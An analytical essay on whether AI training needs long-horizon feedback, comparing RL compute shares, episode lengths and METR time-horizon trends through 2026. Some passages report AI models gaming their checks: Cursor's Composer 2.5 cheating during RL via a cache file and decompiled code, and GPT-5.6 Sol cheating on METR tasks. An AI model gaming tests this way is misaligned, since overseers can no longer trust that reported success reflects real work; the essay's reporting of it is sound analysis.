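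A curriculum removes much of the steep increase in experience that a pretrained agent would otherwise need, but the agent still has to train on long episodes. Suppose a developer starts with one-hour tasks and doubles their length eight times, to about eleven days, with the same number of episodes at each stage. All the earlier stages together take slightly less experience than the last one. Total experience therefore still grows roughly in proportion to the length of the longest task, as in Cotra's formula, unless the agent needs fewer and fewer episodes as the tasks get longer. Partial transfer makes such a decrease plausible, but none of these experiments measured it for tasks lasting days.

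## How the leading models have been trained since 2020

Since 2020, AI companies have gone from training models like GPT-3 only to predict text to adding reinforcement learning (RL) with longer and longer episodes. The compute used for each stage and the length of the episodes are evidence about the horizons that capable models need, although this training was not a controlled experiment. The evidence is also incomplete, because the companies with the strongest models publish the least.

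### From predicting text to working as agents

Until about 2023, most progress came from more pretraining. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord credits much of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. OpenAI then scaled pretraining up another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but quietly retired that model.

Meanwhile, developers had added a second stage to make models more helpful. They used RL with the kind of reward model Cotra had described, which learns to predict people's ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a later method, DPO, replaced the reward model and the RL with a single round of supervised training. The horizon was short with either method, since an answer of, say, 500 tokens lasts less than two subjective minutes.

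The third stage began in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both companies trained their models with RL on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding.

DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so GRPO has the same noise problem as other policy gradient methods.

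Developers then extended RL to agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line many times in one task. DeepSeek-AI generated more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts for the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to produce examples for the final model. It then trained the final model with thousands of steps of RL on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once, and software for RL on sequences of a million tokens.

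### RL's share of training compute

Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (all training after pretraining), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That ratio then fell quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU hours of RL for R1-Zero, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

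Two models reached much higher shares. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, cited in Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, suggests that RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports that the coding model's post-training used more compute than its base model's pretraining.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning-related post-training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, it would match pretraining after eight months, close to when Grok 4 appeared. Growth has to slow after that, because once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in post-training multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

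The percentages for V3.2 and Composer 1.5 cover all post-training, while R1-Zero's covers only RL and is measured in chip hours. RL consists largely of generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's share would be about 1.9% in FLOP.

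Trial runs complicate the count further. For the fully open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), post-training took about nine days, partly because the developers ran each stage several times to find good settings. Pretraining still took most of the GPU hours. Using a smaller base model also raises RL's share, even if the amount of RL stays the same. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller base model for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

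For closed models, RL's share of training compute is mostly a guess. Nobody outside the companies that train them can say with confidence whether it was 20% or 60% for a leading model in 2026. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached a one-to-one ratio of RL to pre-training compute but were probably not far off. Total compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative, and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

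*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in experiments on small models, the best share rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Shares close to the best one gave similar results. The upward trend was more robust, but it was measured on models about a thousand times smaller than the leading ones.

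### The largest training runs

The largest known training run as of July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Larger runs may well have happened in secret. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which was trained five years earlier with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so compute grew about 4.4-fold a year between the two. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI kept the fivefold figure and estimated that training costs had grown 3.5-fold a year.

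*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes older Epoch AI figures in which training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year) about 10.7-fold a year. With the newer figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute, the increase would be about 15-fold. The older figures drew on companies' plans as well as past data, which may explain part of the difference. If algorithms did improve threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

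Pretraining had become expensive to scale while RL was still cheap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, so the run would have occupied around half of them for three months. If RL made up 1% of the training bill, developers could increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total.

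### What more RL achieves

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to measure how performance improves with RL compute. For a fixed model and set of problems, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute so far, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets the steepness, and was about 2 for their best recipe in one comparison. With B = 2, a model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a tenfold increase in compute, after which more compute adds little. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half closely.

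Raising the performance ceiling required changes other than more compute. A larger model surpassed the final performance of an eight-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the answer limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early learning but led to a higher ceiling. This would be expected if the model learned something extra from longer episodes, but the higher limit also let it reason for longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of delayed feedback.

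Ord found much slower gains in OpenAI's charts for o1. Using a hundred times more RL raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while using a hundred times more computation when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for RL, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord also used estimates that a model needs 1,000 times more computation per answer to match 100 times more pretraining, which is one jump between GPT generations. RL would then have to grow a millionfold to match the same jump. He estimated that RL had already grown that much by October 2025 while at most doubling total training costs, because it started so small, but another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million.

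The two analyses are hard to compare. Khatri and colleagues trained and tested on different problems from a single collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, while OpenAI has not disclosed its training problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, which have few data points. It adds that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, and that OpenAI had little reason to economize while RL was cheap.

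Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also suggests modest returns. It describes steady progress in 2025 without very large jumps, despite large increases in RL. Diminishing returns seem likely, but outsiders cannot yet estimate the rate precisely.

### How long an episode lasts

At three-quarters of a word per token and 3.5 words per second, an episode falls in Cotra's medium range if it has between about 4,700 and 4.7 million tokens. An episode of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, or six subjective hours. Few developers publish the average length of their episodes, but many publish length limits.

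*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports an average of 10,979 tokens over 42.5 turns for an agent trained on tasks in simulated everyday apps and rewarded only for the outcome. Only 0.18% of attempts reached the 32,000-token limit, so limits can greatly overstate typical lengths. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a limit of 30,000 tokens and 60 tool calls for agents that plan trips. At the upper end, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) mentions episodes of "hundreds of thousands of tokens".

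| Training | Tokens per episode | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, app tasks | 10,979 on average | 39 minutes |
| Khatri and colleagues, mathematics | up to about 14,000 | 50 minutes |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning*, travel planning | up to 30,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Khatri and colleagues, longer answers | up to about 32,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Illustrative agent task | 100,000 (assumed) | 6 hours |
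| Composer 2.5, coding | 300,000 (assumed from "hundreds of thousands") | 18 hours |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, longest sequences | up to 1 million | 2.5 days |

All of these are in the medium range, and the longest would have to be almost five times longer to reach the long range. An agent can keep working past its memory limit, though. During RL, Composer 1.5 learned to summarize its work when it reached that limit and then continue, several times if necessary.

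Under Cotra's written definition, the horizon is longer than one episode, because one attempt rarely shows whether a change to the model helped. *Explore More, Drift Less* used 32 attempts per task at each step. Together, those attempts last about 21 subjective hours, which is still in the medium range.

Cotra also worried that long episodes would take too much calendar time. Running many episodes in parallel has solved this problem at these lengths. The app-using agent practiced on only 90 different tasks, but it went through 259,200 episodes, or about 19 subjective years, in 42 hours on 64 GPUs.

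### Averaging text prediction and long episodes

Adding RL barely changes the average horizon, because the average is taken over data points and pretraining has so many of them. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for the larger version of V4, then adds RL in episodes of 100,000 tokens. The averages below assume that each pretraining data point lasts one subjective second, Cotra's minimum. The episode length and the amounts of RL are illustrative.

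| RL experience compared with pretraining | Number of episodes | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 million | 1.1 seconds |
| Equal | 330 million | 2 seconds |
| 10 times | 3.3 billion | 11 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 330 billion | 16 minutes |

Even if RL and pretraining provide equal amounts of experience, as the Grok 4 chart suggests, the average horizon length is only two seconds. RL would have to provide about a thousand times as much experience as pretraining to bring the average into the medium range. The average is the right figure for calculating total training compute, but it doesn't show that half of the experience in the second row comes from six-hour episodes.

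The weights are also easy to get wrong. The AI Futures Project suggested as a rough picture that training might be 90% text prediction, 9% short tasks such as simple coding problems, and 1% everything else. Suppose the short tasks take five minutes and the rest take six hours. If the percentages are shares of compute, the average horizon is 1.1 seconds. If they are shares of data points, it is about four minutes, and the six-hour tasks use almost 90% of the compute.

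### How developers get feedback sooner

Several of the shortcuts Cotra imagined in 2020 are now common practice. The simplest is to score work with tests instead of waiting to see whether it succeeds in the world. To create some of the training tasks for its Composer 2.5 model, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program. The model earned its reward by rebuilding the feature so that the program passed its tests again. It sometimes cheated, in one case by finding the name and inputs of a deleted function in a leftover cache file, and in another by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

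Tests make feedback easy to get, but it still arrives at the end of the episode. Cursor also gives the model feedback at the point of a mistake. In an episode with hundreds of tool calls, one attempt to use a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that step, such as a list of the available tools, and observes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This shortens the horizon for that behavior from the whole episode to a single message.

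DeepSeek uses models to grade attempts at tasks that have no test. In training V3.2, it used a separate list of criteria for each general task. It trained V4 to judge attempts as well as make them, and reports that this took only a small set of human annotations. A model can grade an essay or a plan within minutes, but it may misjudge consequences that take months to appear.

DeepSeek went furthest in merging its specialist models. It trained more than ten of them with RL, then had V4 write its own attempts at tasks and trained it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at every token. This let V4 learn from long episodes without its main feedback coming at the end. The specialists' RL still took compute, so the method shortens the horizon only for the final model.

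Imitation gives an agent a similar head start. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, researchers had a DeepSeek model attempt 5,000 planning tasks, kept 1,198 successful attempts, and trained smaller models to copy them before starting RL. They chose RL tasks that were 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard so that the agents would succeed at some of them.

Other developers adjust the tasks as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, and Cursor kept selecting and creating harder tasks during training. The method in *Elastic Horizon* (2026) changes the permitted episode length during training. It reduced token use by up to 25% in the most compute-intensive phase, and by 11% at the end.

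### Did pretraining do most of the work?

People who expected short horizons can point out that every leading model still starts with trillions of tokens of text prediction. Better pretraining also makes RL more effective. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that improving the model's text prediction improved its performance after RL. The first reasoning models also needed very little RL. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods let a developer spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and match a model with $200 million of pretraining. So little RL could hardly have taught models the underlying skills from scratch, and more likely taught them to apply what they already knew to longer tasks.

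The alternative reading is that long-horizon training was necessary but came late. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains in capability to more RL. Epoch AI notes that RL has enabled models to do tasks that they previously could not do however long they were given to think. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI probably built GPT-5 without a substantially better pretrained model, and considers this some evidence of weak returns to pretraining. On this view, developers did the cheap part of the training first and are now training on the longer horizons that Cotra expected.

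The compute figures support the first reading so far. Rohin Shah argued for a short average horizon on the assumption that training on long tasks would take much less compute than pretraining. That assumption apparently did not hold for Grok 4 and Composer 1.5, but the additional training only roughly doubled Grok 4's total compute. Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis implied more than a thousand times as much compute as her short-horizon one. Training on medium-length episodes has added to the compute used for pretraining without multiplying it by the length of the episodes.

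That could change if models need far more RL before they can transform the economy. If Ord's estimate of the returns to RL is even roughly right, long episodes could come to account for most of the training compute. The record also provides little evidence about the long-horizon hypothesis, because no published training run has used episodes as long as it assumes and no model has yet transformed the economy.

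### Will long-form data run short?

If developers do need longer episodes, they may lack the material for them. The internet contains many finished research papers and programs, but few complete records of the failed experiments, discussions and revisions that led to them. A model may be unable to learn to manage a project for months without many such records. Models cannot write realistic records because they cannot yet do the work, so companies would have to pay people to record themselves doing it. That could delay progress by years, or perhaps decades.

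The AI Futures Project acknowledges the shortage of long tasks. If a model had to learn from a billion ten-hour video games, it would have to play for ten billion hours, and there are not a billion video games. But the group doubts that each project length needs its own training. Mark Zuckerberg spent about twenty years building Facebook by working on one stage at a time, such as programming the website, raising money and hiring people. A model with these skills and general abilities such as planning, memory and learning might combine them to complete projects of any length. The group therefore expects that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks.

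RL also reduces the need for records, because it requires only a task and a way to score the result. DeepSeek's 85,000 prompts came from an automated process, and Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

Synthetic tasks are a good way to address the shortage of long training tasks in software, where tests are plentiful. Creating thousands of month-long business or research projects with reliable automatic scores would be much harder, and Epoch AI listed the supply of RL environments among the possible limits on further growth. The argument from general skills depends on how well abilities transfer from short tasks to long ones, which the experiments with small models covered only partly. If the shortage were already severe, growth in the length of tasks that leading agents can complete should have slowed as that length approached the length of the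 available training tasks.

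## The measured growth in the length of tasks AI agents complete

There is no sign of such a slowdown in software. METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the leading agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

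The length of tasks an AI agent completes, called its time horizon, describes the finished model. It does not measure Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes the model's training, though forecasters often treat it as if it did.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it records two hours.

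Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, within limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. The curve can be written as

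chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same formula gives 80%.

METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a logistic curve with a slope b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and at least a 90% chance only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

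Success on individual tasks doesn't follow the curve closely. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR uses the time a human needs to measure a task's difficulty, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times have little background on the task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also requires the work in a task to form a coherent whole, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

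### From two hours to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported the original seven-month doubling time and estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

In January 2026 METR revised its task collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 to 31 in the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models. (METR rounds it to seven months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half.) The more recent trends became steeper:

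| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Much of the change came from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time is accurate enough to show rapid growth, but it moved by a fifth when METR replaced some of the tasks, so it is too rough to settle a close comparison.

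The estimates for single models are much less certain:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
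| GPT-6 Astra, on newer tasks | about a working week | no comparable figure |

The intervals widen because there are few very long tasks. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take. None of the tasks took over 30 hours, according to a METR (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

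Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the estimate depended on how it treated the model's cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

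*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which includes much longer tasks. Without these, METR could not have measured GPT-6 Astra. But most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, as Faisal notes, so "a working week" is how long people thought a task would take, mostly without having seen anyone do it.

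Progress in early 2026 led Cotra to raise her own forecast. On January 14, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. By March Cotra had joined METR, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* she called the January forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

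A working week is about 40 hours, well above her January median and less than half her March guess. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so neither forecast has been cleanly tested.

### Two quantities called horizon

A language model trained only to predict text has an effective horizon length of about one token. It might still debug a program for an hour if every step, such as reading an error message or changing a line, resembles something it learned from text. A StarCraft system that learns from the results of ten-minute games has a far longer effective horizon length but could not do any of METR's tasks.

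In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander treated the length of tasks AI can complete as if it were the effective horizon length. He wrote that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were about to reach tasks that take a day, so Cotra's "seconds" anchor was ruled out. The short-horizon hypothesis is about feedback during training. His conclusion would follow if the hypothesis instead claimed that a model able to do tasks lasting seconds would transform the economy. Even allowing for better algorithms, the largest known training run used only about a hundredth of the compute in the hypothesis's median estimate.

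The absence of transformative AI is so far only slight evidence against the hypothesis that training with quick feedback is enough to produce it. If the hypothesis is true, we should see models complete longer and longer tasks before they become transformative, and we have. A model's ability to complete day-long tasks would count against the hypothesis only if the model needed a great deal of training on day-long tasks to acquire it.

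The AI Futures Project argues that people who can write a short program well can usually write a long one, and that more time generally helps them with a hard task. But in METR's original experiments, extra time stopped helping the AI agents once a task was beyond them. The AI Futures Project also points to Claude playing Pokémon. Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person would finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and repeating itself.

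It argues that models are weak at tasks they have had little practice with, including long ones. People practice long tasks as they grow up, by writing term papers, finishing video games and maintaining friendships. They also learn from fewer examples than models do and benefit from what evolution gave them. On this account, time horizons grow because companies keep adding longer tasks to training and models get better at learning from few examples.

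By METR's formal definition, the people in its experiments had a time horizon of only about an hour, because many of them gave up. The AI Futures Project plausibly attributes this to low motivation, since few people will spend months on an artificial task for modest pay. The experiments therefore never measured how well people do on very long tasks, which limits the comparison with AI agents.

The history of the trend partly supports the view that practice on longer problems leads to longer time horizons. Time horizons were already growing between 2019 and 2023, when developers trained models almost entirely on text, and GPT-4 reached a few minutes that way. They grew from minutes to hours later, alongside RL on reasoning and agent tasks. But the same training also taught models to reason at length before acting and to notice their mistakes, which would help with long tasks even if the practice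 problems were short.

There may also be a limit to how long the practice tasks have to be. Cotra pointed out that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and people nearly always split work that would take one person years. She suspected that most very long software projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks. A colleague had suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, because that time grows more slowly than the time one person would need.

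If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size by keeping good records and handing pieces to each other. Eighty hours is 288,000 seconds, within the range of Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis. She doubted splitting up projects would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Some tasks may be impossible to divide, such as a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture.

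### Growth in task length and growth in compute

If the compute needed to train an agent grows in direct proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete, task length cannot grow faster than effective compute. Task length grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8-fold if it doubles every four. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's older figures, or about 15-fold using its newer estimate of growth in training compute.

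A more general version lets the compute requirement grow as task length to some power k:

k = log(yearly growth in effective compute) / log(yearly growth in task length)

A value of 1 means that cost is proportional to length, and a value of 2 means that it grows with the square. These are the values if all the growth in effective compute went into making tasks longer:

| Doubling time of task length | Growth per year | k at 10.7-fold | k at 15-fold |
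|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 89 days (since 2024, revised tasks) | 17-fold | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The long-run trend is compatible with required compute growing as the square of task length. The recent trends are close to what would be possible if required compute were proportional to task length. Even for the steepest trend, the implied exponent is below 1 by less than the uncertainty from the doubling time, so the growth of time horizons does not refute proportionality.

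It does not confirm one either. Some of the extra compute went into larger models, which were better at tasks of every length. If larger models used half the compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude, every k in the table would halve. The seven-month trend would then fit compute needs that grow in proportion to task length, and the four-month trend would suggest that they grow more slowly than length. k also depends on which compute is counted. Training compute alone grew about fivefold a year, which is slower than task length has grown recently, so leaving out algorithmic progress would wrongly suggest that compute needs grow more slowly than task length. RL compute grew much faster for a while. If it grew tenfold while task length doubled, k would be 3.3.

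The total amount of compute is more informative than its growth. Grok 4 is a useful example because there are public estimates of both its training compute and its time horizon. Pretraining probably took about half of its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. METR estimated Grok 4's time horizon at 109 minutes on METR's original tasks, with an interval of 48 minutes to almost four hours.

If Grok 4 had needed as many data points as it used in pretraining, but each with a horizon of 109 minutes instead of one second, its pretraining compute would have been 6,540 times larger. That is about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 3,000 times what xAI used for the entire model. For Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, the multiplier would be 43,200. No reliable public figure exists for Opus 4.6's training compute, but Anthropic could not have hidden a run thousands of times larger than Grok 4's.

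Models therefore learned to complete tasks lasting hours with far less training than the natural horizon of those tasks would imply. This is the strongest evidence from time horizons against setting H in Cotra's formula to the length of the task. It is weaker evidence about how many long episodes a model needs on top of its pretraining. If the training required has a large fixed part and a small part proportional to task length, as in the digit-naming experiment by Hilton and colleagues, the proportional part could be too small to notice for tasks of a few hours but very large for tasks of a few years.

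Total compute also predicts time horizon poorly from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used roughly three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, though one of the two estimates is speculative. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4 had a time horizon of 86 minutes, slightly shorter than Grok 4's, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

### What else could lengthen the measured tasks

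Developers might have trained their models on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original estimates relied on only 14 or so tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, and METR's public documentation describes each one. A company could hire contractors to write more tasks like them, and OpenAI has said openly that it trains for these skills. This need not be dishonest, since customers want these skills, but it would make time horizons grow faster on METR's tasks than elsewhere.

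Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved through this easier range, which could account for some of the apparent acceleration after 2023. It cannot account for the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

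Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts by people and for tasks that METR had timed with only a few people or none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

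AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that most of the increase probably came from AI doing research. Effective compute may therefore have grown faster in 2026 than the older estimates imply. That would raise the values of k and make the recent growth in task length even easier to reconcile with a compute requirement proportional to task length.

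The trend also appears beyond METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and general computer use, for which the data were often less reliable. METR describes similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most of that spread must come from something other than task length.

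### Easy to check or short

The length of tasks AI agents can complete may depend on how easily they can check their own work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considered software tasks that are easy to verify and don't require many new ideas. He estimated that the public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, given a budget similar to the cost of human labor. That was about 20 times their time horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected a factor of about four. At 90% reliability, he thought the time horizon was much shorter, perhaps only hours or days.

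Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that would each take a person between three and 30 years, along with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. He judged that they did between three months and a year of useful work on each. One of the resulting programs came close to a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. The agents tended to stop too early and had to be told to keep going.

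Similar agents made between a few days and slightly over a week of progress on a research problem that other people had already worked hard on. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue.

These numbers are rough, because they are one researcher's impressions of his own experiments and he did not disclose the projects. But there are public examples of similar projects, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Greenblatt cites a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely without help, and Cotra mentions a web browser and the conversion of a huge game to another system.

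Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and then keep changing the program until it passes them. If the agent makes a bad decision, a test fails and it can try something else. A mistake then wastes some time instead of ruining the project, and an agent that can always recover from its mistakes could in principle continue indefinitely.

Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can reward the model automatically. Greenblatt tried to separate the two effects by comparing tasks that agents can check themselves with tasks that only the developer can check, for instance with a hidden answer. Agents seemed to do far better when they could check their own work. They seemed to do only slightly better on tasks that only the developer can check than on tasks that nobody can easily check.

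If that impression is right, error correction explains more of the success on month-long projects than practice on long episodes does. The longest episodes in published training runs last about 60 subjective hours, while three months of human work is about 500 hours. Subjective hours and human working hours are not quite equivalent, since agents often need fewer steps than people do, but these agents are unlikely to have practiced on episodes nearly as long as the projects.

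Agents do much worse when the results are harder to judge. They were less successful on the messier tasks in METR's original collection, and METR found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities.

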